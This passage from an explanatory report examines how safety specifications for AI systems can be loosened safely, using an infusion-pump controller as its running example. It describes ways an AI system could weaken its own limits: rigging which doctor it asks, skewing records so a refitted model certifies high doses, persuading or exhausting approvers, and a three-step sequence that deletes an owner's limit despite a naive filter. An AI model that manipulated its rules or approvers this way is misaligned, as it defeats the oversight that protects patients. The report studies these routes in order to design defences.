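Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than with the plain log to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. At that rate, an attacker with three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

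These volunteers judged single actions, whereas an approver of safety specifications judges lasting changes and should have more time for each. But the approver also has to connect a request with earlier ones, which was the hard part of the experiment.

### Loosening without changing the text

A manipulator may loosen a specification without altering its text by changing the world model or a definition. Suppose the limit for serious overdose is 10 in a million treatments and the world model estimates a policy's risk at 30 in a million. If someone changes the model so that its simulated patients clear the drug faster, the estimate might fall to 8 in a million. The policy would then pass, although real patients would face the same risk as before.

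Changing a measurement can also loosen a rule. If the flow sensor shows 10 when the pump delivers 12, a rule of "at most 10" permits 12 in practice.

The people who maintain models, definitions and sensors are normally seen as supplying evidence, and the hospital may not realise that they can also loosen the specification. An AI system can gain the same ability. Suppose the hospital refits its world model every week to the controller's own records. If the controller gives high doses only to its most robust patients, the records will make high doses look safe, and the refitted model may certify them for everyone.

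If the hospital sent every model update to the approver, the approver would have to review a steady stream of updates, many of which are honest corrections. For example, a better estimate of how patients clear the drug will often make some policies look safer and others more dangerous.

A partial solution is possible when a policy has to be acceptable under every model in a class M. The permitted set is then

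S = ⋂ Sₘ, taken over every model m in M,

where Sₘ contains the policies that are acceptable under model m. Adding a model can only remove policies from S, so the updater could add models freely while the approver controlled removals. However, this is another tightening-only rule. If the updater added a model that was mistakenly pessimistic, it would keep blocking good policies until the approver removed it.

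### When does an AI system gain from influencing its rules?

A loosening never lowers the best score a system can reach. If U(π) is the score of policy π, and the old permitted set S lies inside the new set S′, then

max U(π) over S′ ≥ max U(π) over S,

because every policy that was available before is still available. So if engineers train a controller only to get as many patients as possible to a target level of the drug, a higher limit may raise its score even if it makes patients less safe. Whether training also encourages the controller to bring about a higher limit depends on whether its actions can affect the rule.

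*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies systems that learn their objective while pursuing it. In its main example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent, and a banker's rewards are easier to earn than a doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

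The pump's updater could be in the same situation. Suppose it asks one of two doctors whether the limit should be 10 or 12, and earns points for treating patients within the limit the doctor names. It can earn 10 points under a limit of 12 but only 1 under a limit of 10.

| How the doctors would answer | What the choice of doctor affects | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| One would say 12 and the other 10, and the updater can predict which | The updater can choose the limit | Riggable |
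| Each is equally likely to say 12 or 10, independently of the other | The average result stays the same, but the choice settles the limit when the doctors disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They always agree, and 12 and 10 are equally likely | Nothing; the answer only reveals what both doctors think | Uninfluenceable |

In the paper's terms, a reward function R assigns a score to each complete history h of actions and observations. A learning process is unriggable if no policy can shift the average reward function that the system expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, so that

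P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments.

The history then provides evidence about the right objective but cannot change what it is.

If the updater can predict the answers, it scores best by asking the lenient doctor. It still does so if that doctor replies slowly and the delay loses it a point under either limit, because 9 points is still more than 1. The updater therefore accepts a delay that makes treatment worse whichever limit is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system maximising its score under an unriggable process never accepts this kind of guaranteed loss.

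A system may also gain by not asking. In one of their simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that had asked neither gave "doctor" and "banker" equal weight. It learned to go straight for the banker's money without asking, which earned an apparent score of 4.9 but a score of −0.1 by the doctor's objective. An updater that treated an unanswered request as half a permission could likewise learn to avoid the committee.

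The proposed remedy is to base the objective on what would have happened without the system's influence. For the pump, the limit could be the one doctors would have chosen if the hospital had never switched on the updater. The updater could gain nothing by choosing a lenient doctor. But somebody would have to work out what the doctors would have chosen, and define that question precisely in advance.

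Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system runs. A loosening procedure lets people change the rules of a running system, so its designers should expect the system to keep some opportunity to influence those changes. The theorems describe a system that pursues its learned objective perfectly, but a real system may never discover this opportunity.

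Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to look for such opportunities before building a system. Engineers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if a path of arrows leads from the system's decision, through that variable, to its score. For the pump, the path might be:

controller's doses → patient records → committee's decision → permitted range → controller's score.

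The records, the committee's decision and the range all lie on this path, so the controller could gain by influencing any of them. Engineers could break the path by scoring the controller as if the range had stayed at 2 to 10. In a similar example, Everitt and colleagues reward a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so the system gets no extra reward for changing the user's opinions.

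The test shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and it depends on the engineers knowing the causal links. It also doesn't show that the controller is trying to sway the committee. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive exists if the best policies would benefit from control over a variable, while an intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing the policy it did.

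Approvers' standards can also change as they work with a system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences an AI system can alter. In one example, showing a man conspiracy theories scores −100 by his original values, but once he believes them, each further exposure scores +100 by his new values. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each moment does best, over three or more steps, by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. By the same logic, a system scored on its approvers' current satisfaction could gain by making them more lenient.

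Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count, and all eight either risk unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. Scoring everything by a person's original preferences can lock those preferences in even if the person later has good reasons to change them, much as a tightening-only rule preserves the mistakes in a baseline specification. A stricter option requires the system's behaviour to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have, but in some of the examples only inaction meets that requirement.

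### Can an AI system persuade its approvers?

The formal work shows when an AI system would benefit from exerting influence, but not whether it could do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on this so far, from four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. On average, the AI systems shifted opinion further than every group of human persuaders. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. Some of the debaters then had about eight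 hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, and still trailed by 4.1 points.

The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI systems to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. The AI systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with this limit and about 37 without it. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A system that could send an approver unlimited text might have the same advantage.

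The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some or all of a £1 bonus to a charity after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI system raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the fundraisers by 6.6%.

These participants were people taking online surveys who discussed politics or gave away small sums. None was an expert approver or had professional responsibility for the outcome. A committee of doctors can demand the original records, consult colleagues and take a week to decide. Expertise may also help them resist persuasion, although the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would not choose to take part in such conversations may respond differently.

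The effects mostly faded. Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for a loosening procedure, because an approver has to be persuaded only once. The pump can deliver 12 units as soon as the committee agrees, and the new limit stays in force after the doctors' enthusiasm has worn off.

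### Wearing approvers down

An AI system may not need to persuade anyone if its approvers have stopped reading its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these are probably routine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, and Anthropic published it to support moving away from manual approval. Hyrax, a technology blog, reports that in a test of the same product, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If this second-hand account is accurate, a proposer could more easily get a dangerous request approved by sending many harmless ones first.

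Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to prevent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the requests for these seven. Another group first wrote standing rules, which cut requests to about 11 on average. This group approved 66.8% of the out-of-task requests that still reached them.

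Yan found that this group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. The comparison is imperfect because some participants were not randomly assigned to the group, and each person's own rules determined which requests they saw. Approving a request wasn't always a mistake either, since some people may have welcomed an unrequested call to check a flight. But the study doesn't support the idea that people who write their own rules will guard them well.

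Fatigue becomes more dangerous if a system learns from the approvals it produces. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect tiredness. Suppose a doctor has approved 12 units forty times in a row, and the updater proposes making 12 the permanent limit on that evidence. If the doctor was approving by habit, the forty approvals are weak evidence that the dose is safe. Salerno and colleagues also want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, a refused proposer can keep looking for another route to the same result.

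### Having no procedure is also risky

Refusing all loosenings would stop any manipulation that works by getting the approver's consent, but it would help an attacker who wants to make the system useless. Under a tightening-only rule, an attacker who uses a forged laboratory result to get the pump's range cut to 2–3 units has to succeed only once, because the range can't be widened again. Key pinning had a similar weakness, since an attacker who briefly impersonated a website could lock visitors out of the real one.

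The attacker can also exploit a procedure for reversing such changes. After provoking a cut to 3 units, the attacker could support a request to "restore" the limit to 12. The committee might see this as an urgent repair and overlook that the baseline was 10.

People blocked by a specification may also find a way around it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who avoid constant permission requests by turning them all off, which the company calls unsafe in most situations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some of those users had accepted the risk and removed the protection altogether because the approval procedure meant answering hundreds of requests in a session.

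If the hospital's committee can't loosen the pump's limit, staff might bring back an older pump that has none. Suppose 5,000 of every 100,000 treatments need 12 units. If the committee allows 12 units for those patients and the risk of serious overdose is one in 10,000, the hospital should expect 0.5 serious overdoses among them. If the committee can't allow it, and staff use the old pump for 1,000 of those treatments at a risk of one in 500, the hospital should expect two, and the other 4,000 treatments would be too weak. On these figures, a loosening procedure would be safer than none even if its abuse caused one additional serious overdose. The old pump would also leave no record of refusals or high doses, so the committee would have less evidence that the limit was wrong.

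This argument depends on people being able to get around the specification, as a nurse can by fetching another pump. A customer who uses an AI model on its developer's computers can't switch off the developer's safeguards, though the customer may move to a less careful provider. The argument also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. If one mistaken loosening could kill thousands of people, a few unrecorded workarounds and many wrongly refused requests may do less harm than a procedure that somebody could abuse once.

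## Which rules protect a loosening procedure, and what if those rules are wrong?

Several parties may set limits on one AI system. The hospital chooses the pump's range, the updater narrows it for a particular patient, and a pharmacy program adds a limit when two drugs interact badly. Neither program should be able to weaken the hospital's limits, but each will sometimes need to withdraw a limit it set by mistake. The system can allow this safely only if it records who set each limit.

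### Changes from partly trusted parties

*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents whose owners let other people or programs answer some of the agents' requests for permission. An answer can also contain a change to an agent's rules. The paper works out which of these changes a system can accept without ever losing one of the owner's restrictions.

Let R₀ be the owner's original rules and M(R₀) the set of actions they forbid. Each accepted change turns the current rules R into new rules u(R). A filter, the program that accepts or rejects changes, is safe if everything in M(R₀) stays forbidden whatever the other parties do. Theorem 1 covers systems that keep no record of who wrote each rule. A filter that can read the current rules is then safe if and only if every change it accepts satisfies

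M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R).

So a change may forbid more, but it may not permit anything the current rules forbid. This filter is safe for the same reason that a chain of tightenings is.

The theorem also rules out any more permissive filter. Suppose the pump's limit is 8 units an hour and the updater asks to raise it to 10. The change is harmless if the hospital set the limit at 10 and the updater later lowered it, but it breaks the hospital's rule if the hospital set the limit at 8. Without a record of who set the limit, the filter receives the same rules and the same request in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, and the only safe answer is no. A tightening-only rule is therefore the best that a system without such a record can do with changes from parties it only partly trusts.

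A filter that can't read the current rules has to be even stricter, because it may accept only changes that would be harmless under any rules. A filter that can read them may let someone delete a limit of 10 if a limit of 9 remains. But checking a change against the current rules can be slow. Fei and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-hard for rules that mix different kinds of wildcard, so no known method is fast in every case.

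The theorem covers every check that uses the rules, not just the most obvious one. Suppose the hospital's drug cupboard unlocks for anyone listed as a permitted user in the pump's settings. Adding a name then opens the cupboard to another person, even though it doesn't raise the pump's dose limit. In 20,000 simulated runs, filters that followed the theorems for every check kept all the owner's restrictions. A filter that protected only the main permission check lost a restriction elsewhere in more than a third of the runs.

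### Letting each party withdraw its own limits

With a record of who wrote each rule, a system can accept more. Let R_c be the rules that party c wrote. Under Theorem 2, the filter accepts a change from party e if and only if

M(u(R)_c) ⊇ M(R_c) for every party c other than e.

Each party can then lift the restrictions that it alone imposed, and nobody else's.

Suppose the hospital's limit is 10, the pharmacy program's is 9 and the updater's is 8. The pump obeys all three, so it stops at 8. If the updater withdraws its limit, the pump can go up to 9. If the pharmacy program then withdraws its limit too, the pump can go up to 10, but neither program can take it higher. Letting programs withdraw their own limits removes one of the main drawbacks of a strict tightening-only rule, under which a program like Marín and Chaudhary's Autopilot can't reverse its own mistakes.

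The filter has to protect each party's rules separately. Fei and colleagues show that the updater can get past a more natural check in three steps. That check tests each change on its own for whether it permits anything that someone other than the requester currently forbids.

| Step | Upper limits in force afterwards | Does the change permit anything new? |
|---|---|---|
| The updater adds its own limit of 10 | Hospital 10, updater 10 | No |
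| The updater deletes the hospital's limit | Updater 10 | No, because its own limit still applies |
| The updater deletes its own limit | None | Yes, but only things that the updater alone forbade |

Every step passes the check, but the hospital's limit has been deleted. A filter that follows Theorem 2 rejects that deletion, because the hospital's own rules would then forbid less than before.

The simplest safe version compares only the labels that show who wrote each rule. A party can delete or replace only the rules it wrote, so the filter doesn't have to interpret the rules. This version rejects some harmless changes, but in Fei and colleagues' tests it was about a hundred times faster than filters that compare rules. Labels also help when the hospital stops using the pharmacy program, because the hospital can then remove exactly that program's rules. Without labels, it might delete an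 identical rule of its own.

A cruder record, such as a snapshot of everything the hospital's rules forbade at the start, is enough to protect the hospital. But a system that can't distinguish the two programs can't let the updater withdraw its own limits while stopping it from removing the pharmacy program's. Fei and colleagues found that, in several widely used agents, a party trusted only to answer requests could weaken the owner's restrictions. Their theory correctly predicted whether the restrictions would survive in all 13 permission designs they examined.

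The guarantee assumes that every change passes through the filter, that nobody can forge the labels, and that everyone's prohibitions apply together. If the cupboard instead opens for anyone on any party's list, one party can loosen the rule for everybody by adding a name, and knowing who added it doesn't prevent this.

A safe change can still hurt a patient, because the theorem protects only the hospital's restrictions. Suppose the updater lowers the limit to 8 for someone with failing kidneys, and a doctor sees this and so doesn't add her own limit. If an attacker then persuades the updater to withdraw its limit, the patient may receive 10 units. The doctor can prevent this by adding her own limit of 8, even though it changes nothing at the time.

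### Separate roles and waiting periods

The theorems treat the owner's original rules as fixed, so they don't cover raising the hospital's own limit from 10 to 12. That change needs a procedure, which an attacker will try to exploit.

One protection is to have different parties propose a loosening, gather the evidence and approve it. A deceived updater then can't both write a request and select the records that support it. Fei and colleagues cite a 1987 precedent from computer security, in which Clark and Wilson separated the right to certify a procedure from the right to carry it out.

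But separating the roles can increase the risk if an attacker needs to control only one of them. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining control of each party in a given year, independently of the others. If one party both gathers the evidence and approves the change, the risk is 1%. If two parties split these roles and the attacker can succeed through either, the risk rises to about 2%. It falls to 0.01% only if the attacker needs both. To make both necessary, the approver has to check the original records instead of trusting a summary, and the evidence-gatherer has to sign the final change too. This takes more time and more qualified people, which a small hospital may not have.

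A waiting period between approval and effect gives people time to spot a forged request, or to reconsider one that an AI system argued too persuasively. How much it helps depends on how quickly they notice the problem. If the hospital discovers half of the remaining stolen passwords each week, a one-week wait would stop half of the loosenings that thieves obtain, and a four-week wait would stop about 94%. The wait only helps if someone is looking for problems, so the hospital should announce pending changes to people who took no part in approving them.

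Waiting also harms patients if the loosening is correct. If three new patients a day need 12 units, a four-week wait leaves 84 patients without the right dose. The hospital could treat urgent cases under a supervised exception, though attackers would then ask for exceptions. A tightening that responds to a known danger shouldn't have to wait.

### Limits on total change and on time

A rule about total change guards against someone splitting a large loosening into small ones. For example, the hospital could require a full review of any change that takes the risk of overdose above twice the baseline. If each change raises the risk by 10%, the eighth would trigger the review. The drawback is that early requests use up the allowance, so a badly needed eighth change could require a full review because of seven earlier changes of little value.

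The baseline can also become outdated. If the hospital switches to the weaker solution and the right range is now 12 to 14, distance from the old range of 2 to 10 is no longer a useful measure of danger, and the hospital needs a new baseline. But replacing the baseline hides earlier loosenings, so it should require at least as much scrutiny as the largest loosening the procedure allows. Keeping the old baseline on record lets later reviewers see what changed.

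If a temporary loosening expires automatically, it can't become permanent just because everyone forgot about it. One of the designs that Fei and colleagues classify as safe accepts other parties' additions only for the current session and ignores their attempts to remove rules. Expiry wouldn't be enough by itself, because an attacker may need a permission for only a few minutes, and an hour at the wrong dose can kill a patient.

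Frequent expiry also creates work. If a hospital has 200 exceptions that each last a month, its staff must make 2,400 renewal decisions a year, which takes 200 hours at five minutes each. They may start renewing out of habit. One remedy is to require a short account of what happened to patients under the exception before anyone can renew it. This slows renewals but gives the approver new evidence.

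### Reversing a loosening that does harm

The hospital can also decide in advance that the old limit will return if patients are harmed under the new one. This protects patients whether the approver made an honest mistake or was deceived. The hard part is choosing how much harm should trigger the return.

Suppose 5,000 treatments a year use the new limit of 12 units. The hospital considers one serious overdose in 10,000 treatments acceptable and one in 1,000 dangerous.

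| Old limit returns after | Chance of reversal within a year if the rate is acceptable | Chance of reversal within a year if the rate is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One serious overdose | 39% | Over 99% |
| Three serious overdoses | 1.4% | 88% |

The sensitive trigger would often cancel a good loosening. The less sensitive one rarely would, but it is activated only after three patients have been seriously harmed. Monitoring blood pressure as well would give an earlier warning, but no monitoring can warn early enough when a single event could be catastrophic.

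An attacker who wants to make the pump useless could also fake the harm. So the monitoring program should add a separate limit under its own name instead of changing the hospital's rule. After a false alarm, the hospital could then withdraw that limit without having to justify 12 units again.

### A core that no procedure can loosen

All of these protections can fail if an attacker deceives or controls enough people. Even then, a fixed core limits the damage. SELinux, a security system for Linux, has something similar in its "neverallow" rules. When administrators assemble a new policy, these rules block any rule that would permit a specified operation, as Fei and colleagues describe. The pump's 15-unit ceiling, which no approver can raise, would be a fixed core.

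The core has the same weakness as a tightening-only rule for everyone, though on a smaller scale. If the hospital changes to a solution a third as strong, patients who needed 6 units will need 18, and nobody can approve the increase. The designers could avoid this by limiting the amount of drug, in milligrams an hour, instead of the volume of liquid. But the pump would then depend on a correct figure for the solution's strength, and someone who falsified that figure could bypass the core without changing it.

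This suggests keeping the core small and reserving it for outcomes so bad that no plausible benefit would justify permitting them. A designer also needs to be confident that the definition of the outcome will still make sense years later, which is easier for a lethal dose of a known drug than for most harms people fear from advanced AI.

### Incentives to ask for help

The rules so far restrict what an AI system can do. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) instead look for incentives under which an AI system gains from acting more independently only when this doesn't harm the human. At each step, the system chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can replace the system's proposed action or shut the system down only if the system asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

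Each side has a value, which is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The main theorem requires two conditions:

1. Whenever one side changes its policy and the other does not, its own value changes by exactly as much as a shared quantity Φ. Games with this property are called Markov potential games.
2. Apart from its effect on Φ, being asked more often never benefits the human. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

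The first condition lets us write the two values as

V(AI) = Φ + U(AI) and V(human) = Φ + U(human),

where U(AI) depends only on the human's policy, and U(human) only on the AI system's. Suppose the pump's controller stops asking a doctor before it goes above 8 units, and its value doesn't fall as a result. The doctor's policy is the same as before, so U(AI) is too, and therefore Φ can't have fallen. By the second condition, U(human) hasn't fallen either. The human's value is the sum of the two, so it can't have fallen. The same holds for a series of such changes, as long as none of them lowers the system's value.

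But the theorem compares acting alone with asking a particular human, who may be a poor overseer. Suppose the doctor approves every request without reading it. Asking her then prevents no overdoses and only takes up her time. If she and the controller share a reward that deducts something for each question, both gain when the controller stops asking. The theorem holds, but the dangerous doses go ahead as before. Evidence that approvers grow careless is therefore a reason to improve the oversight before relying on the theorem.

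### Can anyone check the conditions?

Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as requirements that a designer should build in, and don't claim that they hold naturally. The easiest way to meet them is to give both sides the same reward, with a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for each question and each act of oversight. Both conditions then hold automatically, and an engineer can confirm from the training code that the two rewards are identical.

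However, this reward needs a list of the unsafe actions in every situation, which is itself a safety specification. If the list wrongly includes giving 12 units, the reward penalises a treatment that the patient needs. The human's "value" in the theorem then isn't what the human cares about, so the theorem can't reveal the mistakes that a loosening procedure is supposed to correct.

The guarantee also becomes much weaker if the two rewards differ slightly. Suppose each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and γ is the factor by which rewards lose value from one step to the next. A change that benefits the AI system can then lower the human's value by up to

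4κ / (1 − γ).

If κ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the loss could be as large as 40. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without entering lava. The penalty for an unsafe action was 50, and the cost of a question was 0.1. A disagreement no larger than the cost of one question could therefore permit a loss almost as large as the penalty for an unsafe action. This is a worst case, and the agent still learned to avoid the lava when Overman and Bayati gave the two sides different costs.

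Outside a training program, nobody has a formula for what a doctor values, and engineers can't be sure that an AI system pursues the reward they trained it on. Engineers can look for counterexamples, such as a situation where the controller scores better by acting alone but patients do worse. One clear counterexample would show that the conditions don't hold, but even many harmless cases wouldn't prove that they do.

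The more realistic experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had to carry out a task with ambiguous instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI system asked for help at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. But a second language model, trained alongside the first, played the human. The result therefore shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the reward already identifies what is risky. The experiment didn't test how the arrangement would work with a tired doctor, or one whom the AI system could persuade.

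### When the procedure itself is wrong

The meta-specification, which sets the rules for changing the specification, can contain mistakes too. It might require a signature from a committee that the hospital has since dissolved, or more evidence than the hospital could ever collect. It might also be too lax and let one doctor approve a change that should need three. To correct any of these mistakes, somebody has to change the meta-specification itself.

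It isn't clear whether a stricter or more permissive procedure for loosening rules is safer. A procedure that permits fewer loosenings protects patients from bad ones but also blocks more corrections. If the updater could freely add requirements to the procedure, an attacker could trick it into requiring a hundred signatures, and the hospital could never loosen anything again. So the AI system shouldn't be able to change the procedure in either direction by itself.

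People can also get around a procedure by changing it first. Suppose raising the pump's limit takes signatures from four of the hospital's five senior doctors, but changing the number of required signatures takes only three. Three doctors can lower the requirement to three and then raise the limit. To prevent this, changing the procedure has to be at least as hard as the hardest loosening it controls.

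Constitutional lawyers have argued for decades about the same manoeuvre, in which a legislature repeals the clause that protects a rule and then changes the rule. The constitutions of Germany, Italy, Portugal, France and Brazil all contain clauses meant to prevent certain principles from being amended. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (Da Silva, 2004) discusses Brazil's clause, which protects the federal form of the state, the vote, the separation of powers and individual rights. The clause doesn't list itself among the things it protects, and the Brazilian scholar Ferreira Filho concluded that the legislature could lawfully remove it with one amendment and then abolish a protected right with another.

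Da Silva rejects this. He argues that a higher authority gave the legislature its power to amend, and that no body can extend a power it was given in this way. On this view, the clause protects itself even though its text doesn't say so. Some German states, including Hesse and Bremen, explicitly protect their equivalent clauses, which he considers redundant.

In software, a rule that explicitly protects itself wouldn't be redundant. A court can recognise an unwritten limit, but a program enforces only the conditions written into it. If the pump's core forbids rates above 15 units and nothing protects the core from deletion, anyone with permission to edit the file can delete it. The protection therefore has to cover itself. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives an example: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended."

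### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

One procedure can govern changes to another, but the chain has to end with a rule that no higher rule controls. Either nobody can change that rule, or people change it by following the rule itself.

The Danish philosopher and jurist Alf Ross argued that a rule can't lawfully be used to change itself. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument as a logical inference. Applied to the hospital, it goes like this:

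1. Under the current top rule, a change to the procedure is valid if and only if two doctors sign it.
2. Two doctors sign a new top rule, under which a change is valid if and only if three doctors sign it.
3. Therefore the new rule is valid, and a change needs three signatures.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, because the two rules give different results for a change with only two signatures. An inference from consistent premises can't be valid if its conclusion contradicts one of them. Ross concluded that such a change is also legally impossible.

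Suber argues that the inference fails even if the two rules never apply at the same time, because the new rule gets its authority from the old one and so the argument needs both. Ross tried to solve the problem by supposing an unwritten higher rule that authorises changes to the top rule, but then nobody can change that higher rule.

Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that using an amendment rule to amend itself is contradictory, but does not think this matters. By his count, 47 of the 50 American states have used their constitutions' amendment rules this way, and no court has struck down any of the changes. He thinks law ultimately depends on what citizens and officials accept, so it can work with a paradox but not with a rule that nobody may ever change.

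Despite the paradox, the pump's software can check the signatures under the old rule, store the new rule and use it from then on. But the code that performs these steps now acts as Ross's unwritten higher rule, because it makes the pump follow whichever rule is currently stored. Anyone who can replace that code can change any rule it applies. In practice, the people who run the pump have a last resort like the one Suber describes, since they can stop using the software and install something else. A designer can rely on that only if people will still be able to replace the system when they discover the mistake.

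### Fixed, harder to change, or up for renewal

A fixed top rule gives the strongest protection against attackers who gain control of the approvers, but any mistake in it is permanent. Even a sensible rule can fail as circumstances change. Suppose every loosening needs three of five digital keys, the rule doesn't allow replacements, and each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing their key. The chance that fewer than three keys remain is about 5% after ten years and 21% after twenty. Once that happens, the specification can only become stricter, even if nobody attacked it or chose that outcome.

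The top rule can still be corrected if changing it requires a harder procedure. The hospital might require the agreement of four of its five senior doctors, the approval of an outside regulator and a wait of three months. If several of the doctors left at once, the regulator could replace them so that the hospital could still meet the requirement. But this gives the regulator more power over the top rule, so an attacker who deceives it can do more damage.

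Suber describes a "see-saw" method in which rule A governs changes to rule B and rule B governs changes to rule A, so neither rule amends itself. The hospital could let only the regulator change the doctors' procedure and only the doctors change the regulator's. Neither side could then widen its own powers alone. But if they cooperated, they might reach almost any result through a series of changes, so reviewers would need to compare the outcome with the original procedure, not just the previous version.

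Designers also have to decide whether approvers can make a rule permanent. Suber uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between "self-embracing" and "continuing" power. Self-embracing power lets a body do anything, including permanently limit its own power, while continuing power lets it do anything except that, so it can always change its mind. If the doctors have self-embracing power, an attacker who deceives them once could have them make a bad limit permanent. Continuing power avoids this, but it also means the doctors can't make a good limit permanent to protect patients from later doctors' mistakes.

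Periodic renewal requires people to reconsider the procedure even if no one has noticed a fault. Da Silva quotes an early version of this idea from the French declaration of rights of 1793, which denied that one generation could subject later ones to its laws. If the hospital's procedure expires every five years, a mistake that appears at a random time will be reviewed after two and a half years on average. But each renewal also gives attackers an opportunity. If they have a 1% chance of capturing each renewal, they have about an 18% chance of capturing at least one of twenty.

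If nobody agrees on a renewal and all restrictions lapse, an attacker can remove them just by delaying the vote. If the power to loosen lapses instead, the same delay leaves the hospital stuck with a rule that allows only tightening. It is safer to keep the current specification in force and give the regulator the power to loosen it until the hospital adopts a new procedure.

For a device like the pump, a harder procedure with regular reviews seems better than a fixed top rule, because mistakes are likely and the damage from one bad loosening is limited. A fixed rule makes more sense when the worst outcome is more severe and people are more confident that they have described it correctly. A mistaken fixed rule also does less harm if it binds only the AI system. Suppose the pump's software can never change who approves its limits. If that is stricter than necessary, people have to do some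 work that the software could have done, but they can still correct everything else.
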